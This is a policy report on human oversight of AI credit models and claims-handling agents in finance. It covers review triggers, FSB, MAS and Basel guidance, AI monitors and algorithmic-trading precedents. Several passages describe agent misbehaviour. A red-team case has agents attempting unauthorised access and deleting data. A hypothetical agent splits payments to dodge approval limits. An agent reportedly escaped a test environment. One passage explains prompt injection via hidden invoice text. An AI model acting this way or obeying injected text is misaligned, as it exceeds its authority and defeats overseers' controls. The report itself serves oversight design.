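| The AI refuses | The customer may lose something she needs | Harmful approvals |
| The amount is large | A mistake in either direction costs more | Small loans that matter a lot, and large ones split into several applications |
| The decision is hard to reverse | An appeal would come too late | Harm that builds up slowly, such as years of overpriced premiums |
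| The customer is vulnerable | The same mistake hurts her more | People who have not told the firm about their situation |
| The model has low confidence | The model is more likely to be wrong | Confident mistakes |
| The data conflict | The reviewer has something specific to check | Errors that appear consistently in all the data |

Low confidence is different from a score near the cut-off, though the two are easily confused. A model might put Dana's chance of default at 12%, with a plausible range from 4% to 30%. Confidence is then low, and her true chance of default may well be below the bank's limit of 8%. If the range is only 11% to 13%, confidence is high, although the score is just as close to the limit. The Financial Stability Board's draft treats the range of a model's output as part of its performance, because a single estimate can hide how uncertain the result is.

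The bank should then check whether each trigger catches enough wrong decisions to justify a review. For example, it could re-examine 200 past refusals in which the recorded salary had dropped suddenly. If 30 were wrong, the error rate is 15%, and such cases are clearly worth reviewing. If only two were wrong, reviewing them mostly wastes the officers' time.

Triggers also need to change with the model's performance. The same draft suggests that firms can respond to poor test results with more intensive human oversight, often just until they fix the underlying problem. During the three weeks it takes to repair the software, Dana's bank could have an officer read every refusal based on bank statements. It could then go back to reviewing selected cases.

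### Referrals in American mortgage lending

American mortgage lenders have sent selected cases to people for decades. Lenders submit applications to automated underwriting systems, such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor. If the borrower wants a loan insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, these systems use the FHA's scorecard, TOTAL, which rates the application "Accept" or "Refer".

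A "refer" rating from TOTAL means that a human underwriter must assess the application, a process called manual underwriting. The underwriter examines the borrower's documents, compares debts with income, and can also consider strengths such as substantial savings. The rating is not a refusal, and under FHA policy a lender may not reject a borrower solely because of it.

Some applications rated "Accept" also go to an underwriter. The FHA's handbook lists facts that require the lender to downgrade an application to "Refer", such as a recent foreclosure, a steep fall in business income, or relevant information the system could not evaluate. These triggers don't depend on the scorecard's rating, so they can catch an application it rated highly by mistake.

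However, manual underwriting takes longer and costs more, and lenders may set stricter rules than the FHA's. Some don't offer manually underwritten loans, so a borrower who needs one has to find another lender. Human underwriters may also be worse than the machine at judging complicated finances, as they were at the car lender that assigned applications at random.

### What triggers miss

A model can assign high confidence to a wrong result. The credit model at Dana's bank calculated her risk correctly but from the wrong salary, so the error did not lower its confidence score.

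If the bank had sent scores between 8% and 15% to an officer, the officer would have reviewed Dana's application, which scored 12%. But suppose the software had missed her salary altogether and the model had returned 25%. Because that score is outside the range, the bank would have refused her application automatically and no one would have reviewed it, even though the mistake was larger.

One remedy is to compare the model's output with another source and refer the case to a person when the two differ. In its draft, the FSB calls this benchmarking and considers it most helpful when the second model uses different data or a different method. For Dana, the bank could have compared the salary in her statements with a figure from her employer. A second model that read the same statements with the same software would have repeated the mistake.

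Reviewing only refusals misses harmful approvals. Suppose the bank approves 4,000 loans in the month in which it refuses 1,000 people, and 2% of the approved borrowers can't afford their loans. That makes 80 harmful approvals that nobody reviews, compared with 30 wrongful refusals. Better Markets warns that instant approval makes it very easy to extend unaffordable credit to the people least able to bear it. The bank has some reason to check, because it also loses money if borrowers default, but high fees or a quick sale of the loans can weaken that incentive.

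Triggers that check one file at a time also can't reveal unequal treatment of a group. Better Markets describes a lending platform that makes over 90% of its loans without human involvement. An independent monitor found significant differences in approval rates between groups of the platform's applicants.

### Random samples and appeals

A bank can find mistakes that its triggers miss by reviewing a random sample of the remaining decisions. In the earlier example, 15 of the 900 refusals that raised no flag were wrong. A careful reviewer who re-examines 100 of the 900 should find one or two of these mistakes. In about one month in six, the sample would contain none, so a single clean sample would not show that all the refusals were correct. Over six similar months, the reviewer would probably find about ten mistakes. If five of them involved parental leave, the bank would know to fix how the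 system handles it.

By the formula, each of these reviews loses about $29 on average, because only about 1.7% of the unflagged refusals are errors. The bank can reduce that loss by having a second person confirm a reversal before it takes effect. But the formula leaves out the main benefit, which is that repairing the software helps every later applicant with the same problem.

The sample of decisions that people review should include approvals as well as refusals. Reviewers can check whether a borrower's income and spending supported the loan, without waiting months to see whether the borrower misses a payment.

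Appeals find wrongful refusals much more efficiently, because the customer often knows what went wrong. Suppose that 30% of appealed refusals are wrong and that reviewers correct 90% of those mistakes using the new documents. Even if each appeal costs $30 to examine, the average gain is about $480.

But many people don't appeal, and a borrower who has just received an unaffordable loan has no obvious reason to complain. Random samples cover both groups, though reviewers find few mistakes per hour this way. A bank that uses triggers also needs appeals and random samples, since the three methods miss different mistakes.

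### What officials and consumer groups say

The officials Alexander quoted on 21 May 2026 were talking about generative AI, which produces text or other content. They warned that having people check individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before introducing the AI.

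This warning is a good reason not to rely on review alone, but a weaker reason to give up reviews. Whoever is responsible for a process has to learn whether it works, and examining real cases is one of the best ways to do so. The warning also applies less directly to an ordinary credit model, because an officer can often check its refusals against a payslip.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum at the end of June that having "a human in the loop for all agent actions is unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). Part of the reason is the pace of change. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) noted that the length of software tasks the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months by 2024.

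She objected only to human approval of every action an AI agent takes. In a 2024 speech that the law firm Slaughter and May quotes, she had asked where the Bank might accept automated decisions and where, "and to what degree", it should want a human in the loop. She expected stricter oversight in higher-impact areas such as credit risk assessment. Her 2026 speech also pointed towards new rules. Seers reports that she saw possible gaps in the existing framework and that the Bank was considering market-wide kill switches for faulty trading models.

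The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the consortium, which advises the Bank on AI, had raised similar doubts in February. Michelle Bowman, who chairs a committee on supervision at the FSB, encouraged firms to focus on materiality and proportionality, Roland reported in July in *FSB official says banks replying to AI proposal should focus on materiality* (2026). Both concepts favour reviewing selected cases.

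In its final guidance, published on 15 October, the FSB now treats more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also wants firms to set risk-based triggers for agents to seek approval.

Two public-interest groups had pushed for firmer limits during the consultation, in response to the FSB's draft rather than the officials' remarks in May. Better Markets agreed that accountability for the whole system matters, but wanted a named senior person to answer for the results of every important or high-risk use, even if the firm could not explain a particular decision. It also proposed a strong presumption against full autonomy for agents that handle customers' money or make legally consequential decisions about them. The firm would have to justify full autonomy, so that customers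 would not be left to discover that no person had been involved.

Finance Watch, a European public-interest group, argued that human intervention is "impractical, if not impossible" because AI systems are black boxes whose outputs people cannot analyse. That goes too far for a case like Dana's, since an officer could correct her salary without understanding the model. The argument is more convincing where the inputs are right and only the calculation is in doubt. Finance Watch concluded that voluntary practices would not be enough and asked for binding standards.

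These groups were a small minority. Most of the replies listed by the FSB (2026) came from financial firms, technology companies, consultants and trade bodies. None came from a dedicated data protection authority, although Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which includes the country's privacy commission, did reply.

However, data protection authorities have taken positions that limit how far firms can follow the officials' advice. For example, a British bank might make one manager responsible for its whole lending process and have staff review only flagged cases. Under the UK Information Commissioner's draft guidance, the bank would still have to provide the safeguards for solely automated decisions to every applicant it refused without human review.

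## Can people oversee AI agents that act in many steps?

People can set limits on an AI agent in advance and approve its most important actions, but they can't realistically check everything it does. A credit model produces one result, which an officer can confirm or override. An agent may read documents, search databases, write to the customer and order a payment, with each step depending on the ones before it, and it may finish before anyone looks.

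### One insurance claim

Suppose a pipe bursts in Dana's kitchen and she claims €6,800 from her home insurer. An AI agent handles the whole claim in about two minutes.

| Stage | What the agent does | Where a person could step in | Can the insurer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks Dana for photographs and the repair invoice | Probably not worth a person's time | Yes |
| 2 | Reads the invoice and the policy | Check a sample of files | Yes |
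| 3 | Looks up repair prices | Approve any source not on the agent's list | Yes, unless it has sent out private data |
| 4 | Decides what the insurer owes | Approve refusals and reductions | Yes, until Dana relies on the answer |
| 5 | Orders the payment | Approve large payments | Often not |
| 6 | Writes to Dana and closes the claim | Review if she objects | Yes, but she may not object |

The invoice has two pages, and the agent reads only the first. It misses €2,600 for a new floor and decides that the insurer owes Dana €4,200. Everything it does afterwards is correct for a claim of that size. The insurer has a person approve only payments above €5,000, so nobody checks this one. Even if someone did, a screen showing "pay €4,200" would not reveal the second page.

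The payment limit stops the insurer from overpaying. A more useful trigger for Dana, who could be underpaid, would send the claim to a handler whenever the agent proposes to pay less than the customer asked for.

An agent that is reliable at each step may still be unreliable overall, because small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to process an insurance claim, gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its own mistakes. It would then complete 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of claims without an error. With 200 steps, the figure would be about 13%. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) noted in its June draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, and many mistakes are harmless, so the 82% and 13% figures are pessimistic.

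Having people check every step is impractical. If an insurer handles 2,000 claims a day and its agent takes 20 steps on each, people would have to check 40,000 steps. At ten seconds per step, that would take 111 hours, or a full day's work for 14 people, and ten seconds is too short to read an invoice properly.

It can also be unclear which step counts as the decision. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as the decision because the lender relied on it heavily. By similar reasoning, a court might find that the agent decided Dana's claim at stage 4, even if an employee approved the payment at stage 5.

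### What the FSB suggests

The voluntary practices in the FSB's June draft include many controls for agents, several of which apply directly to an agent that spends money.

| Control | What it could mean at Dana's insurer | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited actions | The agent may never change a customer's bank details | It does something harmful that nobody thought to prohibit |
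| Human approval for high-risk steps and steps outside the agent's original task | A claims handler approves every refusal | The handler approves without opening the file |
| Human approval or dual authorisation above a set value | One person approves payments above €5,000 and two approve those above €20,000 | The agent underpays, or splits a large payment |
| Restricted access to payment systems | The agent prepares the payment and an employee releases it | The employee releases payments in batches |
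| Audit trail | The log shows that the agent opened only one page | Nobody reads the log until Dana complains |

Splitting payments is a particular danger with software that works towards a goal. An agent told to settle claims quickly might find that two payments of €4,500 go through immediately, while one of €9,000 waits for approval. The insurer can prevent this by applying the approval limit to the whole claim instead of each payment.

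The FSB also suggests giving each agent its own identifier and only the access it needs for its task. If the claims agent starts opening customers' life insurance files, staff should be able to see from the log who or what opened them, and should find out why. A firm can limit an agent's contact with outside systems and other agents until it is confident that the agent can interact with them safely.

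Firms should also try to make their own agents misbehave, so that they find weaknesses before somebody else does. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study in the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer tested its agents this way. People could manipulate the agents into attempting to access unauthorised systems, and one agent attempted to delete data files.

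A claims agent is especially exposed to manipulation because it reads documents from strangers. A fraudster could instruct the agent to approve a claim in full by adding tiny white text to an invoice, and a human reviewer would see nothing unusual. Restricting what the agent can do is a better defence against this than asking someone to reread the invoice.

### What changed between June and October

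The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final text of 15 October. According to CNA, the FSB cited feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks and controls. By then, policymakers were also worried about AI systems getting around safeguards, partly because an OpenAI agent had escaped a controlled test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

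The clearest addition in the final text is that firms should set risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. This builds on the draft, which already called for approval at "appropriate checkpoints" and for triggers to move from one form of oversight to another. But a firm that follows the final text has to write down the conditions. At Dana's insurer, "approval for high-risk steps" would become something like "approval if the agent refuses a claim, pays less than the customer asked for, or wants to use a new source of data".

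The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It says firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes a warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts.

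The comparison with employees had some practical use. A new claims handler has a supervisor, a spending limit and a pass that opens only certain doors, and an agent needs similar controls. However, a manager who has watched a handler do good work for six months can reasonably expect more of the same. An agent that has paid claims correctly for six months may behave quite differently the day after someone connects it to a new database. An insurer that thinks of the agent as an experienced colleague might not test it again after such a change.

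### Singapore's checks before an action takes effect

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), together with financial institutions and fintech companies, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means while the agent is working. Fintech News Singapore says SAFR is meant for agents that can act by themselves, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

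SAFR covers what a firm authorises an agent to do, how the firm assesses a proposed action before the agent carries it out, and what records the firm keeps, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* adds that SAFR covers when to bring in a person. The assessment takes place at what Charltons Quantum calls governance checkpoints, which verify and record the agent's proposed actions.

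Suppose Dana's insurer authorises its agent to pay home claims of up to €5,000 into the bank account it has on file. A checkpoint compares each payment the agent proposes with those limits. It allows a €4,200 payment to Dana's account on file, but sends a payment of €7,000, or one to a new account, to a claims handler. It records each proposed payment and what happened next.

This arrangement suits fast agents because most of the checking is automatic and happens before any money moves. Human-on-the-loop monitoring often happens too late to stop a payment. But a checkpoint can enforce only the limits people set for it. In this example, the checkpoint would let Dana's underpayment through because the agent was allowed to pay €4,200 and nobody had set it up to compare that amount with her claim.

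SAFR has less formal status than MAS's October guidelines on AI risk. Baker McKenzie notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and does not indicate what MAS will do later. A bank in Singapore could ignore SAFR but would still have to show MAS that it controls its agents in some other way.

### Agents and customers in the UK and Hong Kong

The Mills Review's scale of AI autonomy, from operator to observer, is the main British attempt to describe the human role in overseeing agents. The law firm A&O Shearman expects regulators to clarify how the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty apply to autonomous AI.

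In late 2025, British banks were already preparing to offer AI agents to customers. NatWest, Lloyds and Starling said they were working with the FCA on trials, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Such an agent might move idle cash into an account that pays more interest. In a survey for the Mills Review, the FCA found that 20% of consumers would be likely to use AI that acts autonomously within preset goals.

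When a bank offers an AI agent that can move a customer's money, the customer may become the person in the loop, but she usually knows less than the bank about how the agent works. She could approve a transfer to a better savings account without noticing that she can't withdraw the money for a year. The bank would be wrong to treat her approval as a substitute for its own controls.

A customer-facing agent that runs on a generative model probably falls under the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's 2024 circular, which expects a person to check outputs during the early stage. When an agent makes payments, that check is useful only if it happens before the payment.

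### Using AI to monitor AI

If people can't watch every step, a firm can have another AI system monitor the agent and alert them. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the June draft as a move towards this, but the draft says only that monitoring may "in some cases" need to be continuous or performed by AI, with people still accountable.

Suppose the claims agent gets 100 of its 2,000 daily claims wrong. A monitoring system flags 90 of those, along with 95 (5%) of the 1,900 correct ones. Staff then review 185 claims instead of 2,000, and nearly half contain a mistake. This uses their time much better than reading every claim, but ten wrong claims still get through.

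The result depends on the monitor making different mistakes from the agent. If both use the same software to read invoices, both may miss the second page, and the monitor will flag almost none of the claims with that fault. The insurer could reduce this risk by using a different model for the monitor or giving the monitor separate information, such as the total Dana typed into the claim form.

Researchers are also developing ways to monitor several agents that work together. *SafeFinAgent* proposes checking the messages that agents send one another, to stop errors spreading between them. If one agent read Dana's invoice and another ordered the payment, such a check might catch the missing €2,600 in the message between them. *From Tasks to Teams* presents an AI auditor that runs ten tests on a team of agents, scores the risks from 0 to 100 and explains its scores in words. The paper reports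 that the auditor could detect unsafe sequences of actions in trials with six models on three groups of tasks, including financial management.

An explanation in words could help a claims handler decide what to check, but she would also need to know how often the auditor is wrong. People can measure this by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the auditor flags, as they would to test a human reviewer.

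### The precedent of algorithmic trading

Financial regulators faced the problem of speed long before AI agents existed. In algorithmic trading, software sends orders without a person approving each one, and a fault can cause huge losses within minutes.

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to an October 2013 order against the company by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, which still contained old, unused code. That code turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

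Knight's staff were at work throughout. An internal system sent them 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but the company hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old code there too and increased the losses.

The SEC's 2010 market access rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or appear erroneous. Knight had capital limits but had not linked them to the software that sent the orders. The SEC fined it $12 million for breaking the rule.

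EU rules that have applied since January 2018 are more detailed. Trading firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages their systems send. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must shut itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders, and monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds. The American rule doesn't mention a kill switch and relies on automatic blocks.

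Much of this applies to the claims agent. If it wrongly paid €4,900 on each of 2,000 claims in a day, the insurer would lose €9.8 million without any payment reaching the €5,000 limit. The agent therefore needs a limit on its total payments and should stop automatically when it reaches that limit. Knight's experience also suggests that staff should practise shutting the agent down, since people who don't understand a fault can easily make it worse.

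The comparison works less well for protecting customers. Software can compare a trading order's price and quantity with the market in a fraction of a second, but it has no similar test for whether an insurer should have paid for Dana's floor. Knight also had a strong reason to notice its mistake because it bore the losses, whereas an agent that underpays customers slightly improves the insurer's accounts.

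Stopping the system is also simpler in trading. A broker that cancels its unexecuted orders may miss some business, but a health insurer that switches off its claims agent could leave Dana's father waiting for approval of his rehabilitation. The FSB's draft allows for this by counting a gradual handover to human operation as a form of kill switch.

That change works only if the insurer still has enough people who can do the job. Ten claims handlers who each manage 20 claims a day would complete 200 of the day's 2,000, leaving 1,800 customers waiting. Handlers who have spent years approving an agent's work may be even slower when they have to assess claims themselves. DIGIT reports that the FSB's final text identifies workforce deskilling as a risk of AI.

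## Could one global standard for financial AI work?

One binding rulebook is unlikely to work soon, because countries disagree about whether a refused borrower should get a human review. They agree more on giving reasons for a refusal and on managing the model, so a common minimum on those points looks more achievable. International bodies have so far written principles, toolkits and voluntary practices, which banks are legally obliged to follow only if national law or a contract requires it.

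### Who has to follow the international texts

| Text | Written for | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board (FSB): 12 sound practices, October 2026 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Nobody |
| IOSCO: supervisory toolkit, May 2026 | Securities supervisors | Nobody |
| Basel Committee: reports that discuss AI, such as its 2024 report on digital finance | Banks and their supervisors | Nobody |
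| OECD: AI principles, 2019, revised 2024 | Governments, and organisations that build or use AI | Nobody by law; governments that sign up make a political commitment |
| ISO/IEC 42001: standard for managing AI, December 2023 | Any organisation | Firms that promise it in a contract or want the certificate |

In its June draft of practices for AI, the Financial Stability Board said it did not intend to create an international standard and that firms following the practices must still obey local law. The final version is also voluntary. In DIGIT's list of the practices, four concern firm-wide governance and eight concern individual AI systems, with human oversight tenth.

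Supervisors can still assess firms against a voluntary text. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects the practices to influence supervision and advises firms to compare their own governance with them. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), led the drafting, according to a June press release from the FSB (2026). MAS issued its own AI guidelines eight days before the FSB's final text, so a bank in Singapore has good reason to treat the two as related.

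According to Mondaq's summary, IOSCO's toolkit helps supervisors rate a firm's AI by its complexity, the level of human involvement, and the harm it could do to clients and markets. It was written for capital markets rather than consumer loans. Both the toolkit and the international insurance supervisors' 2025 paper are only advice.

The OECD principles come closer to addressing Dana's problem. They call for information that lets people harmed by an AI system challenge its output, but they leave each country to decide who hears the challenge. ISO/IEC 42001 instead covers how an organisation manages AI risks. An auditor can certify that Dana's bank has a system for this, but the certificate doesn't show that anyone compared her salary with her bank statements.

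The Council of Europe's convention on AI is an international treaty that binds the parties that ratify it. The EU, the UK and the US were among those that signed it in September 2024. It would not give banks rules they could apply directly, because each party chooses how to deal with the risks from private companies.

### One refused loan in seven places

Suppose software alone refuses Dana's application for €10,000 in January 2027, using only ordinary financial data. The answers in the table below describe binding law unless marked otherwise.

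| | Can she get reasons? | Can she get a review? | Must a person do it? | Who must oversee the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bank staff, if the model feeds into capital requirements; assigned overseers from December 2027 for new systems |
| UK | Yes, information about the decision and its logic | Yes, she can contest it | Yes | An accountable senior manager; independent validators at banks (guidance) |
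| US | Yes, the specific main reasons | No general federal right; yes in Colorado | In Colorado, if commercially reasonable | People who can challenge the model, mainly at large banks (guidance) |
| China | Yes | Not stated, but she can reject a decision made by a machine alone | Implied | The bank, which may not outsource the management of its risk models |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, a recalculation | Usually not | People at the business responsible for the AI, though it is unclear which lenders this covers |
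| Singapore | Guidance only | Guidance only | Not stated | The firm, in proportion to risk (guidance) |
| Brazil | Yes, except trade secrets | Yes | No | No AI-specific duty yet; general banking rules apply |

Singapore's guidance on reasons and reviews comes from the FEAT principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, which MAS wrote with the industry in 2018. Under these principles, firms should explain an AI-driven decision on request and give customers a way to appeal.

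Six of the seven jurisdictions legally entitle Dana to reasons for the decision, though an American notice may tell her less than a European explanation. The jurisdictions agree much less about review. Only the EU and the UK clearly guarantee her a human reviewer throughout their territory, and Brazil's president vetoed a requirement for human review.

The gap widens if an officer genuinely considered the refusal before it was sent. Dana would keep her US notice, her EU right to a review and, in Colorado, probably her right to a human reviewer. She would lose the UK safeguards for automated decisions, Korea's recalculation and Brazil's review, because those laws cover only fully automated decisions. A global standard would therefore have to define when the right applies as well as what it includes.

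The authorities disagree less in the last column. Most want someone at the firm to test and monitor the model, and they differ mainly on whether to require this or recommend it.

### Differences that one careful process can meet

A bank operating in all seven jurisdictions could meet most of the customer-facing duties in the table with one procedure. It would send every refused applicant the specific reasons and the main data behind them, let her correct the data, and offer her a human reviewer with the authority to change the result. Brazilian law doesn't require a human reviewer, but it doesn't forbid one.

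Some firms already apply the strictest rule everywhere. The International Regulatory Strategy Group (IRSG) complains in its January report, *AI in financial services* (2026), that the EU's AI Act has added regulation across whole companies, because running different versions of an AI system in different countries is impractical. The IRSG speaks for UK-based financial and professional firms, which pay for the added regulation, though borrowers outside the EU might benefit from it.

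No jurisdiction has the strictest rule on everything, though, so the bank has to combine rules from several. It would take the 30-day deadline for notices from the US and the human reviewer from the EU. More human involvement can also sometimes weaken customers' protection. If the bank followed Korea's financial guideline literally and had an officer approve every refusal worldwide, its British customers could lose their right to contest an automated decision unless it also offered a review on request.

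### Where the rules really conflict

Two countries' rules truly conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. This is rare for a single consumer loan, because the law of the borrower's country usually governs the decision, and a bank can follow different rules for its German and Brazilian customers.

Conflicts are more likely over files that cross borders. Under China's personal information law, a company may not give personal data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. If an American court ordered a bank to produce its Chinese loan files, the bank could be unable to comply with both countries' laws. Routine reviews of refused loans are easier to arrange because the bank can keep the files and the reviewers in China.

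The IRSG objects to such data localisation rules because they can leave gaps in a firm's assessment of AI risk. For example, head office may see that loan refusals in one country have doubled but be unable to open the files to find out why. That harms borrowers too. But a government may have reasons unrelated to AI for keeping its citizens' financial records in the country, and an AI standard would not remove those reasons.

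Testing for discrimination could create another conflict. A British lender that meets the data protection conditions may ask customers to volunteer their ethnicity so that it can compare outcomes. Regulation B generally forbids an American lender from asking the same question on a personal loan. If a global standard required self-reported data, the American lender could not comply, so a workable standard would have to specify the result of the test and leave the method open.

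### The case for one standard

The simplest argument for a global standard is that it would save banks repeated work. Suppose a bank uses one credit model in seven countries and spends 200 hours preparing evidence for each supervisor, including 120 hours on the same tests. Seven separate files take 1,400 hours. If all seven supervisors accepted one common file for those tests and the bank added 80 hours of local material for each, the total would be 120 + 7 × 80 = 680 hours.

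The IRSG accepts that common rules normally reduce compliance costs, and says users benefit from lower prices and more innovation. Borrowers see the saving only if competition forces lenders to pass it on. The saving could also free validators to examine payslips that the software handles poorly, which would have helped Dana more than a slightly cheaper loan.

Supporters also fear that firms will choose lax jurisdictions. In consumer lending, a bank can't usually escape a country's rules by moving its head office. The IRSG's own example is an American bank that would come under the AI Act by using AI to lend to EU residents. But a lender can choose where to launch first, so it might test a new model on borrowers who have no right to a review and offer it in stricter countries only after those borrowers have exposed its faults. Governments can also keep their rules loose to attract business.

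Shared suppliers are a better argument for a global standard. Suppose one company sells the income software to banks in all seven places, and each national authority receives 30 complaints from people returning from parental leave. Thirty complaints among thousands may look like noise. Together the authorities have 210 complaints about one product, but they will notice the pattern only if they record such faults in the same way and share the records.

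In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned that the most advanced AI models pose risks to the financial system. According to InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026), he argued that a cyber incident could spread across borders through shared technology providers, and that differences in national law and recovery capacity could make it worse. He was writing about cyberattacks rather than lending, but faulty income software would spread through the same kind of supplier. It would be harder to notice because no bank's systems would stop working. IOSCO's toolkit raises a similar concern about many firms relying on the same AI provider.

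### The case against it

Rules on AI decisions serve different purposes in different jurisdictions. The GDPR protects people from being judged by a machine alone, while the American notice rules grew out of a law against discrimination in lending. China's internet lending measures mainly aim to prevent bad loans. The FSB's concern is financial stability, which Dana's refusal doesn't threaten, so a standard written by the FSB alone would probably focus more on controlling models than on reconsidering refusals. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors, while data protection authorities enforce many of the rights in the table.

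Politics makes agreement harder. The EU has passed a binding AI law, while the US federal government has tried to stop states from enforcing their own. The FSB planned its final report for the American presidency of the G20, and a committee chaired by Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve oversaw the work. Both sides could accept a voluntary menu. A binding right to human review would need much more, including new legislation from the US Congress and a reversal in Brazil.

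The IRSG objects mainly that AI changes too quickly for hard global rules, which risk being out of date before they are finished. The FSB's experience gives this some support. It took four months to drop the "synthetic employees" idea from a voluntary text, whereas removing it from a treaty and dozens of national laws could have taken years.

Technical instructions in a global standard may need an update for each new kind of model, but a rule about reasons and reviews would not. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and France restricted decisions based only on automated processing in 1978. Lenders have changed their methods many times since then, but a refused applicant still wants to know why and to have someone correct any mistake.

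Supervisors also have unequal resources. Suppose a small country's supervisor has four AI specialists to cover 60 lenders, and a proper examination of one lender's model takes a specialist six weeks. If each specialist works 44 weeks a year, the four could complete about 29 examinations in that time, so they would examine each lender roughly every two years. A lender might replace its model twice between examinations, so the country could adopt the global standard in full and still have little idea whether lenders were following it.

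The IRSG notes that regulators compete with firms for people with AI skills, and suggests that firms lend regulators staff or teach them. This could help a small authority quickly, though staff on loan from a bank may bring the bank's view of how much oversight is enough. The FSB's list of respondents includes the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators mainly from developing countries. Authorities like its members would have to enforce a global standard with far fewer specialists than the Bank of England or the Federal Reserve.

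### Whose interests the replies represent

Firms generally want international consistency without detailed new duties. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which brings together trade associations for banks and other capital market firms in Europe, Asia and North America, asked the FSB to keep its practices principles-based rather than prescriptive. Its members would bear the cost of detailed requirements but would suffer little when someone is wrongly refused a personal loan.

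The IRSG similarly wants shared principles, common categories and compatible supervisory tools, which authorities would apply through existing rules. It also wants national authorities to avoid measures that apply outside their borders. The group admits that under a principles-based approach a firm may not know exactly what supervisors expect of a particular use. It prefers that uncertainty to detailed rules, but a customer who needs an enforceable right to a review may reasonably prefer the rules.

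Better Markets and Finance Watch, which wanted firmer requirements, argue on behalf of customers and the public, who are harmed when oversight fails. Neither group would have to pay for the compliance work, and lenders would pass some of its cost on to borrowers through higher interest rates.

### What the Basel standards achieved

Banking already has an influential global standard, set by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. The committee has no legal power over any bank. Its members agree on minimum requirements and then write them into their own law.

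The Committee's first accord, in 1988, dealt with capital, the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb a bank's losses. Governments worried that banks with very little capital could undercut safer competitors abroad. The accord required capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets, after weighting each asset by its risk. Under the current standard method, an ordinary consumer loan usually has a weight of 75%, so Dana's loan would require

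€10,000 × 0.75 × 0.08 = €600

of capital, before any extra buffers. A supervisor in Seoul and another in São Paulo can check the same sum.

The Basel Committee's standards have changed how banks behave. Almost every country with internationally active banks adopted the 1988 accord, including many that had no seat on the Committee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Committee agreed on stricter rules, known as Basel III. By its figures, the core capital of large international banks rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% ten years later. National regulators and investors also pushed banks to hold more capital, so the Committee's rules explain only part of the rise.

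Countries still apply the standards differently. In December 2014 the Committee's assessors rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" and the US rules "largely compliant". The EU received its grade partly because it had exempted many derivatives contracts between banks and companies from a capital charge. It kept the exemption, since the Committee has no power to impose fines and can only publish its grades.

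Start dates differ as well. The Committee finished Basel III in December 2017 and later delayed its start to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU began applying most of the final part in January 2025, and the UK chose January 2027. American regulators proposed a strict version in July 2023 and announced a much softer one in 2024 after banks objected.

Compliance with an AI standard would be harder to compare across countries than a capital ratio. Two countries could both require "review by a person with the authority to change the decision". In one, an officer might spend fifteen minutes on an applicant's bank statements, while in the other, the officer might confirm the refusal in ten seconds. Assessors who read only the laws would give both countries the same grade. To see the difference, they would need evidence from inside banks, such as how many planted errors the reviewers caught,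 and few supervisors collect that today.

### Shared definitions, a minimum floor and mutual recognition

Shared definitions would be the easiest step. The FSB and IOSCO could agree on one meaning of "human-on-the-loop", for example. In its June consultation, the FSB asked whether its glossary definitions were clear, and the IRSG also wants common categories. Supervisors could start by defining the forms of oversight, overrides and serious AI incidents, without waiting for legislation. But these definitions would not change what national statutes mean or give Dana any new rights.

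A minimum standard would do more for Dana. A modest version could require a lender to give specific reasons, correct wrong data and then reconsider the application, and make a named person accountable for the model. That would have been enough to correct her salary record and get her the loan. Even this standard would require Singapore to turn some of its guidance into obligations and the US to create a federal duty to reconsider applications.

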